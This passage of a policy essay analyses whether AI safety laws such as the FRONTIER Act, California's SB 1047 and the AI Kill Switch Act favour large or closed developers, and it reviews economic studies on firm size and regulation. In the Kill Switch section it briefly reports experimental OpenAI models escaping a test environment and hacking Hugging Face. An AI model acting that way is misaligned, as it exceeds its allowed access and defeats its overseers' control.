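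The bill also gives verifiers a reason to report every weakness they can find. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But injured people could hardly ever sue a verifier, because the bill makes licensed verifiers immune from claims except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The Commerce Department would therefore have to do almost all of the disciplining. It could order a second assessment to check the first, and if it did this at random and used a different verifier, it would have a real chance of catching a lenient one.

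Fathom argues that competition will improve the tests because the bill does not require one method. That may be right, but verifiers could also compete by being lenient. Becker and Milbourn's study suggests that rating agencies did this.

### A standard that depends on popularity

The verifiers would all apply the same test, which a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

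A test that weighs a model's total benefits against its expected harm could favour the companies with the most users. Suppose that two models each have a 0.1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, an expected loss of $10 million, and that each is worth $10 to each user. With 100 million users, the first model brings benefits of $1 billion and passes easily. With 500,000 users, the second brings benefits of $5 million and fails, even though it is equally dangerous.

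Some risks grow with the number of users, because more people can misuse the model. For those risks, counting users on both sides is reasonable. But the danger that a spy steals the model, or that it escapes control during development, depends little on how many customers it has. A limit on the risk itself, or a requirement to adopt every safety measure whose benefits exceed its cost, would treat the two developers alike. Because the verifier's duty applies only to the top tier, the bias would mostly affect large developers with fewer users, not start-ups.

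### California's approach to verifiers and auditors

The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Each body would have proposed its own test, and developers could have chosen whether to pay for a certificate. A developer without one could still have released its model, but would have lacked a legal defence against claims for harm.

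A voluntary certificate does not keep anyone out of the market, and a small company may value the defence more than a large one, since a single lawsuit could bankrupt it. The danger is that customers come to expect the certificate. The defence also makes it harder for people who suffer harm to win compensation.

The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. Enrolment is a much lower barrier than a licence, because the agency does not have to decide whose methods are good, but it gives less assurance that an auditor is competent. It may be enough for the yearly audits in Illinois and in the federal bill's middle tier, where the auditor checks a company against its own plan. A new firm could build a record on these audits, which would make it easier to get a verifier's licence later.

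### What the companies want

OpenAI and Anthropic both helped to shape the New York and Illinois laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, Chris Lehane of OpenAI called this "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws create a national standard before Congress acts. The journalist Rebecca Kern, quoted in the same article, therefore expects less industry resistance to a federal law on the same model. According to Amuse on X, the Washington Examiner has reported that OpenAI's lobbyists have also backed regulatory provisions in the FRONTIER Act.

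Anthropic publicly supported SB 53 before it passed. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of frightening people to capture its regulators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, so it could hardly be a plan to crush start-ups.

Amodei's answer deals with start-ups but not with Anthropic's larger rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic had published safety plans before any law required one. Requiring such plans costs them little, while a competitor of similar size without a plan has to write one, hire people to carry it out and pay for the audit. This may give the two companies an advantage, but it isn't a structural bias if the plans reduce risk, because the competitor had been avoiding a cost they were already paying. The law would be structurally biased if it copied details of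 their plans that other methods could replace.

Support for audits extends beyond the companies that would pass them most easily. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates back disclosure and outside audits. Their agreement makes these provisions more likely to pass, but the details could still favour particular parties. According to Capitol Releases, the bill was released after seven weeks of comments on an earlier draft. Researchers could therefore test for influence by comparing the two versions, as with the EU's code of practice.

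The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, wants one national rulebook in place of state AI laws. Its chief economist estimated that overriding those laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

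The savings from replacing frontier safety laws with a single rulebook would go mostly to the largest developers, because companies below $500 million in revenue are already exempt from the laws' main duties. In general, though, a single rulebook should help small companies most, because complying with 50 different laws is a fixed cost.

### The bill in December 2026

The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The June draft would have overridden state rules on how developers build models, but only for three years. The original bill covers fewer subjects than the draft but has no expiry date.

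On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would let stricter state laws stand. It would also expand independent verification and let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, which is close to what Fathom had asked for. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by 1 December Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Representative Ted Lieu was drafting a competing bill on testing and audits, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported, and he too wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

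Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, which convenes on 3 January 2027. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed by then, it will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

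## A duty to shut models down, and developers who publish their weights

Audits and safety plans can favour large AI developers because of their cost. A duty to be able to switch a model off could favour developers that keep their models on their own servers, and can stop them at any time, over those that publish open-weight models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters (or "weights"), and the developer cannot stop the copies on other people's computers, however much it spends.

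A company's size does not determine whether it can comply with a shutdown duty. Meta told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that people had downloaded its Llama 3 models 20 million times in about four months. Meta could not have obeyed a law requiring developers to be able to stop every copy, but a ten-person start-up that only sold access to its own model could have done so easily.

### How California's shutdown clause narrowed

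California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". Legislators changed the definition of "full shutdown" several times.

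In the 8 April 2024 version of the California Legislature's bill, shutting down a model meant stopping it, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers in the possession of "a person". The text did not specify which person, so read literally it covered anyone who had downloaded the model, and a developer that published its weights could never have complied.

This was probably careless drafting, not a hidden ban. Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, argued that the clause applied only to models in the developer's possession, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. The blogger TheZvi had read it the same way in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. The California Legislature's 5 June version added an exception for copies received under a licence "not subject to separate negotiation", which describes most open licences.

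The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exception was hard to interpret. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) then proposed simpler wording, which would let developers build the shutdown into the hardware that runs a model rather than into the model.

| Version | What a full shutdown had to stop |
|---|---|
| 8 April | Every copy and derivative held by "a person" |
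| 5 June | Copies held by the original developer or a computing cluster's operator, except those under non-negotiated licences |
| Committee proposal, 18 June | The model, and any derivatives "controlled by a developer" |
| Final text, late August | The model and its derivatives, but only those "controlled by a developer" |

Under the final wording, a developer that had published its weights could have complied by switching off its own copies. The criticism continued after the wording changed. In August, THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quoted an open letter from the AI Alliance, a group of technology developers, objecting that a shutdown would have to halt "the model and all derivative models". The letter was evidently about the old text, because it also described a performance test that legislators had deleted in June.

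Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists it as failed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended a later AI bill so that it asked developers only to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control.

### Responsibility for other people's copies

SB 1047's final text would still have made developers responsible for some copies they did not control. Before releasing a model, they would have had to take reasonable care to prevent it and its derivatives from causing a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

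The Assembly committee had doubted whether a developer could guarantee the safety of a model that other people might fine-tune (train further on new data). It estimated that a model's behaviour begins to change after about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning. According to a leak, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. A change in behaviour does not always mean a loss of safeguards, but the gap suggests that altering a published model costs almost nothing compared with building one.

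The final text seems to have a gap, because it counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The duty of care would therefore have covered only expensive modifications, although the developer's tests had to consider cheaper ones too. The committee's version had no such minimum, so the gap looks like a drafting mistake.

In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, courts would have considered, among other factors, whether its safety protocol was better or worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models. If most of those developers could monitor their users and withdraw a model, an open developer's protocol would have looked worse even if the developer had done everything possible before release. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, a newsletter post critical of the bill, called it "a kind of purgatory for open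 models".

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. Under the draft that Lieu posted, a company must be able to shut down an AI system that took more than $100 million of computation to develop, but only if the company:

- operates the system, or another system that incorporates it
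- offers it to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism"
- earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates.

A developer that only publishes weights does not meet the first two conditions, unless it runs the model itself and the government treats a download as a "similar mechanism". The draft leaves some room for this, because the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and consider, among other things, how developers make their weights available.

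The duty is less clear for a company that sells access to a model and also publishes its weights. The company must be able to "shut down such technology", and the draft does not limit this to copies the company controls. Disobeying an emergency order could cost it up to $20 million a day. The order must be proportionate, so the company would probably not have to shut down copies it cannot reach, but adding SB 1047's phrase "controlled by a developer" would remove the doubt.

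The revenue condition could even favour open models. Suppose eight cloud companies each earn $100 million a year from running the same open-weight model, while a closed developer earns $600 million from its own. Only the closed developer has the duty, although the eight companies together earn more and each could easily switch off its own copies. Making every large host responsible for the copies it runs would protect people better without preventing anyone from publishing weights.

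SB 1047 would have required operators of very large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources that certain customers used to train or run models. The requirement would have covered only clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second, which would take 100,000 chips if each could perform 10^15. It would not have applied to someone running a downloaded model on a few private machines.

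The AI Kill Switch Act also seems not to cover unreleased models. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) links the bill to an incident in which experimental OpenAI models left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An experimental model has no customers and earns nothing, so the conditions above would apparently exclude it. Lieu's draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed the incident, which may explain the omission. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it.

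### Duties that assume control

A shutdown duty is one of several that assume a developer controls how people use its model. Rishi Bommasani and co-authors observed in *Considerations for governing open foundation models* (*Science*, 2024) that most policy proposals do not mention open models by name but may still affect open and closed models unevenly. In an earlier policy brief of the same title (2023), Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues gave two examples: licensing, and liability for harm that others cause with a model.

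A closed developer can look for signs of misuse, ban an account or change the model, but an open developer can do none of this for copies on other people's machines. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) therefore describes duties over later use as "intrinsically challenging, if not impossible" for open developers. It gives watermarking as another example. A closed developer can mark every image its servers produce, but someone with a downloaded copy may be able to remove the code that adds the mark.

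The liability argument depends on how much harm a release adds. Suppose two equally capable models would each cause $100 million of damage through misuse if nobody intervened, and the closed developer prevents 80% of it. If each developer must pay for the damage its model causes, the closed developer pays $20 million and the open one pays $100 million. The open developer pays more because its model does more harm to other people, so the difference is not a structural bias.

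But suppose the same people would have caused $70 million of damage with other tools without the open model. Its release then added only $30 million, and making its developer pay the full $100 million would overstate the harm it caused. Bommasani and colleagues treat this added harm, or "marginal risk", as the critical question, and in 2023 they found little evidence of it. SB 1047 partly accounted for marginal risk by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

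*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) goes further and recommends that developers not be liable for other people's misuse, as long as the model as developed does not encourage it. The law would then rely on punishing the misuser. That may be enough to deter fraud, but it would do little to stop someone who expects to die in an attack or to avoid being caught.

### Why open release may deserve a stricter rule

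*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* accepts the main premise of the case for stricter duties. Its summary lists the inability to withdraw weights or monitor their use among the distinctive properties of open models. If a model turns out to help people build weapons, the developer can restrict it the same day if it is closed, but anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep using it.

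The limited evidence of marginal risk in 2023 also concerned much weaker models. By July 2026, OpenAI's experimental models could break into another company's production systems. OpenAI could at least stop the models it was running, but nobody could stop every copy of an open-weight model with the same abilities.

How soon developers publish such a model depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. A long gap gives software companies time to use closed models to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers have similar tools. But the gap only postpones the risk, and some defences take longer than others. A city can't replace its water system in the weeks a company might need to fix a piece of software.

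Open developers do have some influence over what happens after release. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes acceptable use policies, in which developers prohibit certain uses. These may deter a company that wants to avoid legal trouble, but a criminal can ignore them.

### Assessment before release

Another duty might protect people equally well and still allow open release. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests that governments could require developers of highly capable models to assess the risks before release, report dangerous capabilities and give government auditors access. Unlike a shutdown duty, these requirements can prevent harm from copies that nobody controls, because they apply before the copies exist. Developers can comply whether or not they plan to publish the weights,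 since they all control their models before release.

The same test should sometimes lead to different decisions for open and closed developers, because a closed developer can count the filters on its servers as protection, while an open developer has to assume that somebody will remove them. The April and June versions of SB 1047 required tests that included fine-tuning by outside experts trying to bring out dangerous abilities. An open model that fails such a test should stay unpublished, even if a closed model with the same abilities can go on sale behind good filters. The heavier burden on open developers follows from the risk. Thieves could also strip the filters from a stolen closed model, so its developer should have to show that the weights are secure.

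Assessments can miss dangerous abilities, and a mistake matters more when nobody can undo it. Suppose researchers discover a missed ability three months after release. A closed developer can withdraw the model then, but if an open model remains useful to criminals for three years, they have 12 times as long to exploit it. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring developers to offer a very capable model only as a hosted service for a few months before publishing the weights. Small developers and universities without enough servers could pay a cloud company to host it.

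On this comparison, the April version of SB 1047, read literally, was structurally biased. It would have blocked every large open-weight model, including harmless ones, while an assessment would block only those that failed. An assessment, combined with a duty to shut down copies the developer controls, could protect people about equally well. This conclusion depends on the tests being reliable. If nobody can tell which models are dangerous, a ban on publishing the most capable ones might protect people better, and the unequal burden would be easier to justify.

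### Who would gain and lose

A duty that ended open release would harm academic researchers, who need the weights to study how a model works inside. The AI Kill Switch Act exempts organisations that operate a model, or make it available to others, for academic or non-commercial use only. The exemption would be little help if commercial developers stopped publishing weights, since few universities could spend $100 million on computation to train a replacement.

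Smaller companies would lose a way to build products without depending on a closed developer's prices. They could keep the models they already downloaded, but these would gradually become outdated. The EU exempts developers of open-source models from some basic duties, but American law could still reduce the supply of new models to European companies.

The effects on foreign developers would vary. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models. A strict American shutdown duty would be hard to enforce against a company with no business in the United States, so American users might switch to Chinese models after Meta and others stopped publishing. The duty would then move market share abroad without making dangerous copies harder to obtain. A European developer such as Mistral would face the same choice as Meta if it wanted American customers.

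Closed-model companies would gain the most from a duty that covered every copy. Free models that customers can run themselves limit what these companies can charge, and the duty would remove new ones from the market. Nobody has measured the effect, because SB 1047 never became law. The AI Kill Switch Act would in most cases favour developers who only publish weights, because it leaves them out and puts its duties on companies that sell access to their models.

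## What the cases share, and whether large firms usually gain

The rules in the eight cases had very different winners. French labour law probably helped small firms, the licence for rating agencies helped three large ones, and the scrubber requirement helped coal mines that it did not even regulate. The cases have more in common in how the advantage arose:

| Mechanism | Case | Who gained | Effect over time |
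|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | Auditor's report under section 404 | Larger listed companies | Faded as audits became cheaper and exemptions spread |
| Fixed costs, and doubts about small suppliers | GDPR | Google | Faded within months, except in advertising |
| Placement of a threshold | French duties at 50 employees | Firms below the threshold | May grow, because a firm that stops at 49 starts the next year smaller |
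| Placement of a threshold | Revenue tests in US frontier AI laws | Developers that spend investors' money and sell little | Not yet measured |
| Drift of a threshold | 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act | The largest AI developers | Likely to grow as computation gets cheaper, but not yet measured |
| Control of entry | Official recognition of rating agencies | S&P, Moody's and Fitch | Persisted long after Congress opened the register |
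| Grandfathering | Exemption for old coal plants | Owners of old plants | Persisted for decades |
| Prescribed method | Scrubbers at new coal plants | Eastern mines with high-sulphur coal | Small, but some utilities still bought scrubbers after 1990 when cleaner coal would have cost less |
| Duty that presupposes a business model | April 2024 shutdown clause in SB 1047 | Developers that keep their weights private | None, because legislators narrowed the clause and the governor vetoed the bill |
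| Unequal participation in writing the details | US rules on toxic air pollution | Regulated industries, at least in access to officials | Unclear |

Not every gain in the table is a structural bias. For example, part of the cost of an auditor's report is unavoidable, and a developer that can withdraw a dangerous model may deserve lighter duties than one that can't.

How long an advantage lasts seems to depend on how easily people can undo the choices that a rule led them to make. A website can add back a small supplier in an afternoon, but a power plant runs for decades, and a fund's contract can name the same three rating agencies for years. A small advantage may therefore matter more than a large one if it affects long-lived investments or contracts.

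A firm's size matters directly only for fixed costs and for thresholds that measure size. These often have opposite effects, because a fixed cost burdens small firms most and a threshold usually exempts them. Under the other mechanisms, a large firm can easily lose. The April version of SB 1047 would have disadvantaged Meta, and the exemption for old coal plants disadvantaged any utility building a large new one.

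### Who takes part in writing the details

Most of these mechanisms are visible in a rule's text. Unequal participation affects a rule earlier, while officials are still deciding what it should say.

American agencies generally publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before finalizing it, so in principle everyone can take part. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied who actually took part in making 90 rules on toxic air pollution that the EPA issued from 1994 to 2009, nearly all the rules of that type. Each rule covered one industry, such as boat building or coke ovens, and based its limits on the industry's cleanest plants. Existing plants had to do at least as well as the average of the best-performing 12%.

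To calculate that average, the EPA needs information about emissions and equipment that companies have and outsiders mostly don't. It also has a legal reason to consult companies early. If a final rule differs too much from the proposal, a court may strike it down because the public had no chance to comment on the changes. The EPA therefore tries to publish a nearly finished proposal, which moves much of the bargaining to the months or years before the comment period. During that time, it does not have to record whom it talks to.

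The comment period favours people who can afford experts, since the proposals are long and technical. Anyone who doesn't file detailed comments loses the right to challenge the rule in court, so the EPA has more to fear from a company with 30 technical objections than from a health charity with two. Once the rule is final, companies can also sue and then negotiate changes in private. Wagner, Barnes and Peters describe a rule on wood preserving that drew comments from 267 individuals and groups, only three of which went to court. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had won changes during the comment period but did not join the lawsuit, and the litigation weakened those changes.

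Law students counted every letter, meeting and call recorded in the EPA's files for each rule. The study's best-known result is that, before the proposals became public, industry groups had on average 170 times as many informal communications with the EPA as public-interest groups did. This result appears in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Sen. Warren's Baseless Criticism of Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, which disputes how Senator Elizabeth Warren used the study.

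Gaps in the EPA's records are unlikely to explain such a large imbalance. But the ratio is large partly because public-interest groups hardly took part. If they contacted the EPA once for every two rules, 85 industry contacts per rule would produce that ratio. Many of those contacts may have been companies answering the EPA's questions about their equipment.

Contacts do not necessarily mean influence, and the earlier studies of influence that Wagner, Barnes and Peters review reached different conclusions. One found that changes between the proposed and final rules tended to favour business. Another found that agencies resisted major changes and that the changes they did make tended to favour the proposal's supporters. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the same split ten years later, between people who see public comment as window-dressing and people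 who think it informs the rules.

The researchers chose the EPA partly because it has a reputation for resisting regulatory capture. They argue that any imbalance there probably comes from the procedure, not from officials who want to please industry. This makes the finding more relevant to other agencies that have to write technical rules using information from the companies they regulate, including those now writing rules for AI.

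The study compares industry with public-interest groups, though, not large firms with small ones. Industry's better access could weaken a limit equally for every plant. Better access could also favour large firms, because a detailed technical comment costs about the same to write whatever the company's size. Counting contacts doesn't test whether it does.

### Large companies that lobby for stricter rules

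The eight cases were chosen because somebody suspected bias, so they can't show how often regulation favours large firms. Several economists have studied the question using data on whole economies, starting with what companies ask for.

In 2009 the US Congress was considering a bill to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Philip Morris, the largest cigarette maker, supported the bill, while its smaller rivals R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it. Critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's main brand. Macedoni and Weinberger (2026) tested whether this split between large and smaller firms was part of a wider pattern in *Lobbying for Regulations*.

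American lobbyists must report what they lobbied on, but not which side they took. Searching the reports for the word "support" doesn't reliably show whether a company wants more regulation, because one that supports a resolution against an EPA rule wants less. The two economists classified a sample of reports by hand, trained an algorithm on the sample and used it to sort more than 20,000 reports by the company's position. The algorithm was right 86–87% of the time.

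Larger companies were more likely to want stricter rules. Among companies with the same amount of capital, support was 12 percentage points higher at the 75th percentile of sales than at the 25th. The pattern was similar when Macedoni and Weinberger measured size by employment or market share.

Their explanation is the same as in the earlier example of two firms, where the large one gained because a fixed cost closed its rival. In a simplified version of their model, each surviving firm's sales grow by the same percentage, so a survivor gains if:

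g × m × R > F

Here R is the firm's revenue, g is the percentage by which its sales grow, m is the share of each extra dollar of sales that remains after the cost of making the product, and F is the added fixed cost. Suppose the rule costs each firm $500,000, sales grow by 1% and m is 20%. A firm then gains only if its revenue exceeds $250 million. A firm with revenue of $1 billion is $1.5 million better off, and a surviving firm with $50 million is $400,000 worse off.

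If the rule instead added the same cost to every unit sold, a large firm would pay more as it sold more. The model predicts that firms of all sizes would then oppose it. (Salop and Scheffman's dominant firm could gain from higher unit costs only because its rivals' costs rose by more.)

Two other results fit this explanation. Size mattered more in concentrated industries, such as drinks, tobacco and clothing, where a firm has more to gain from losing a competitor. It also mattered more where compliance costs are mostly fixed, as in pharmaceuticals and toys.

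Large companies might also support a rule in order to shape it, to show that their products are good, or to improve their reputation. Macedoni and Weinberger tested these three explanations by accounting for companies' lobbying budgets, research spending and social responsibility ratings, and the link between size and support did not weaken. However, these are rough measures of motives, and none directly identifies a company that already meets the proposed standard. Such a company could support the rule because complying would cost it little, as OpenAI and Anthropic could when states began to require the safety plans they had already published.

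The 12-point difference also overstates how much a typical large company differs from a typical small one. Companies with a lot of debt, or with expensive equipment that they can't easily use for something else, tended to oppose regulation. A chemical company may have to rebuild a plant to meet a new rule, whereas a software company can often change its product. Large companies usually own more equipment, so comparing companies with equal capital leaves out a reason many large ones would oppose a rule.

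The estimate also depends on how the reports are sorted. In Macedoni and Weinberger's 2024 draft, an earlier algorithm classified about 97% of the reports with a clear position as supporting stricter rules, although hand-sorting a smaller and less representative set gave 79%. Using the algorithm's classifications, a company with ten times the sales was only about 0.3 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules, before allowing for capital. The earlier algorithm probably missed a lot of opposition, so the newer estimate may well be better, but the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

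The draft covers only listed companies that lobby the federal government, so even the "small" companies in its data have shareholders and a lobbyist, and owners of small factories are left out. Most of the companies' reports don't reveal a position.

Macedoni and Weinberger also compared industries. Where regulation became more intense, more businesses closed, and small firms accounted for the whole increase. More heavily regulated industries also tended to become more concentrated over time. The economists say this does not prove that regulation caused the closures. An industry where small firms were already failing might attract more regulation for another reason, such as an accident at one of the remaining large firms.

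### Regulatory costs and market power

*Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla, 2023) goes further towards showing a cause. When an American agency issues a major rule, it estimates what firms will have to spend and says whether small firms must comply. Singla used machine learning to extract this information for environmental, workplace safety and similar rules from 1970 to 2018. Over that period, the annual cost of these rules rose by almost $1 trillion, or about 5% of GDP in 2018. The average cost was $9,093 per employee at small firms and $5,246 at large ones.

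Singla then compared small and large firms in the same industry, state and year. When an industry's regulatory costs doubled, employment fell by 1.5% at small firms and rose by 1.4% at large ones. The gap was wider, at 7.7%, between firms with 1–4 employees and those with 1,000 or more. Because the comparison is within an industry and state, these figures show how large firms fared relative to small ones, not whether they grew in absolute terms.

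Small and large firms had been following similar trends before costs rose. Singla also found that rules agencies proposed but never adopted had no effect on concentration. This makes it less likely that regulators were targeting industries that were already consolidating.

The largest claim is that regulation explains 31–37% of the rise in American market power, measured by industry concentration and by markups, the gap between prices and costs. The calculation is:

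share explained = (effect of costs on market power × rise in costs) / actual rise in market power

If doubling regulatory costs raised markups by one percentage point, two doublings would raise them by two points, which is a third of a six-point rise. This calculation assumes that an effect estimated from differences between industries also applies to the whole economy over several decades.

A heavier regulatory burden on small firms can't explain why market power began to rise. Singla reports that market power has been rising for three or four decades, but that small firms faced lower regulatory costs than large ones until the early 2000s. The heavier burden may explain more of the later rise. The result also shows that American regulation has shifted at least once between favouring small firms and favouring large ones.

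Singla also sorted the comments that companies filed on proposed rules. Large firms opposed regulation in general but supported rules that would harm small firms. This qualifies the picture from the lobbying reports, since it suggests that large firms don't want more regulation as such but may accept its costs if they fall harder on competitors.

### Why mid-sized firms may bear the most

Singla's cost figures are agencies' predictions. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured what firms actually spent on staff for regulatory work. They used descriptions of 19,636 work tasks to judge how closely each was related to regulation. They then used a government survey of jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill that paid for such tasks. The average share for 2002–2014 was between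 1.34% and 3.33%, depending mainly on whether tax compliance counts.

The share of the wage bill spent on compliance was highest at firms with around 500 employees, where it was 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. The share was also about a quarter higher at the largest firms than at the smallest, though it would be expected to be lower if only fixed costs mattered.

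Trebbi and colleagues considered three explanations for this pattern. Exemptions protect small firms, so the cost rises as a firm grows out of them. Above about 500 employees, firms save money by handing compliance to specialists. They found no sign that the third, lighter enforcement for some firms, played a role. In a separate set of 14 million job advertisements, mid-sized firms asked for more compliance skills than small or large firms did for the same occupation, which supported the general pattern.

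The French threshold illustrates the first explanation within a single law. A firm with 60 employees has all the duties that begin at 50, but it is too small to employ a lawyer solely to handle them.

But the study probably understates the burden on small firms. It leaves out payments to outside lawyers and accountants. In surveys that Trebbi and colleagues cite, outside advice makes up only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but a firm with ten employees is more likely than a bank to rely on an outside accountant. The study also omits the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up systems. It misses firms that closed or never opened because of a rule, since they have no wage bill to measure.

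Singla counts more of the cost of equipment and looks at how firms grow. But agencies make their estimates before a rule takes effect, so they can miss later savings. The two methods also give different totals. Trebbi and colleagues estimate $289 billion in 2014, including equipment, which is less than a third of the increase Singla finds up to 2018. Neither study shows conclusively how heavy the burden is on very small firms.

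### Where firm size does not seem to matter

If large firms could usually get the regulation they wanted, we might expect industries with large firms to have more of it. Law and McLaughlin (2021), in *Industry Size and Regulation*, looked for this pattern in 81 industries across 44 American states and the District of Columbia. They used a database that counts restrictions (words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited") in state regulations and estimates which industry each one applies to. The average industry faced 3,537 restrictions in California and 177 in South Dakota.

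An industry that employed 10% more people in a state had about 0.5% more restrictions there, after allowing for differences between states and between industries. Law and McLaughlin suggest that the large amount of work needed to write a body of rules is more worthwhile for a large industry, or that large industries attract more attention. They found no significant link between the number of restrictions and either the average size of an industry's workplaces or how employment was divided between large and small ones.

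This is evidence against a simple version of Stigler's theory, in which concentrated industries get more regulation. We can infer much less from it about whether the regulations are biased, because a rule that keeps out every newcomer and a rule about fire exits might each contain one "must". The data also describe workplaces, not companies, so a chain with 1,000 small shops looks like an industry of small businesses. They cover state rules in a single year, whereas Singla studied changes in federal rules.

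The largest companies also dominate lobbying less than people often assume. *Testing Political Antitrust* (McCarty and Shahshahani, 2023) analysed nearly a million records of federal lobbying from 1999 to 2017. On average, only 39% of the 100 companies with the highest revenue were also among the 100 biggest spenders on lobbying. By several measures, lobbying was less concentrated than the markets for companies' products, and concentrated industries did not have more concentrated lobbying.

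Larger companies spent more on lobbying, but not in proportion to their size. For example, if spending rose by 5% for every 10% rise in revenue, a company with ten times the revenue of another would spend about three times as much, or roughly two thirds less as a share of revenue.

However, politicians notice how much a company spends on lobbying, not what share of its revenue that is. If a large company employs nine lobbyists and its rival three, the large company can attend more meetings even if it spends a smaller share of its revenue. McCarty and Shahshahani measure spending because they can't measure influence directly, and they acknowledge that companies have other ways to influence politics.

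By contrast, Cowgill and co-authors found that American mergers between 1999 and 2017 led to large and lasting increases in lobbying by both the companies and their trade associations. Following companies before and after a merger tests the effect of growing larger better than comparing industries that differ in many other ways. But companies that merge may also be the ones expecting a political fight. The two findings are hard to reconcile completely, but together they suggest that market concentration can increase lobbying without confining it to a few companies.

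In the EU, LobbyControl's *Big Business Spends More on Lobbying Than Ever* (2026) reports that the largest technology companies and associations declare €73 million a year in lobbying spending, more than those of any other sector. It also reports that the number of organisations with a lobbying budget of at least €1 million has risen by 39, or 29%, since 2020. LobbyControl campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, but the lobbyists declared these budgets themselves. An increase in the number of large spenders can raise total spending without making it more concentrated.

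### How the findings fit together

Most of these results can be true at once because the studies measure different things. Suppose an industry has three firms and two rules. The first requires every firm to keep records, which costs $12,000 a year. The second requires firms with 50 or more employees to provide safety training, which costs $60,000 a year plus 1.2% of payroll.

| | 20 employees | 500 employees | 20,000 employees |
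|---|---|---|---|
| Annual payroll | $1.2 million | $30 million | $1.2 billion |
| Cost of record-keeping, share of payroll | 1.00% | 0.04% | 0.001% |
| Cost of training, share of payroll | Exempt | 1.40% | 1.205% |
| Total | 1.00% | 1.44% | 1.21% |

The mid-sized firm bears the heaviest total burden, in roughly the proportions that Trebbi and colleagues found. But the largest firm still has a reason to support the record-keeping rule, which costs it almost nothing and might close the smallest firm, and to oppose the training rule, which costs it more than $14 million a year. Singla found this behaviour in companies' comments. If the record-keeping rule became stricter, the smallest firm would lose ground to the largest, even though it started with a lighter total burden.

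This industry has two rules whatever the sizes of its firms, so a count like Law and McLaughlin's would miss all of this. The largest firm can get the record-keeping rule without dominating lobbying. It only has to support a rule that others already want for good reasons, as Philip Morris did with tobacco regulation.

Large firms don't gain from regulation in general. They are most likely to gain when a rule's costs are mostly fixed, small firms have no exemption, and competitors are close enough to failure for the cost to matter. If small firms are exempt, the firms just above the threshold are likely to do worst. Under the US frontier AI laws, these would be developers with revenue slightly above $500 million.

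Firms in this position also have the strongest reason to lobby for a higher threshold. In a summary of their research, McCarty and Shahshahani describe how regional American banks did so in 2018. After the banks campaigned intensively, Congress relaxed several Dodd-Frank Act rules for small and medium-sized banks. Banks with assets of $100–250 billion had to undergo the Federal Reserve's stress tests less often. The 12 banks above $250 billion got very little, and now had to compete with slightly smaller banks that faced lighter rules.

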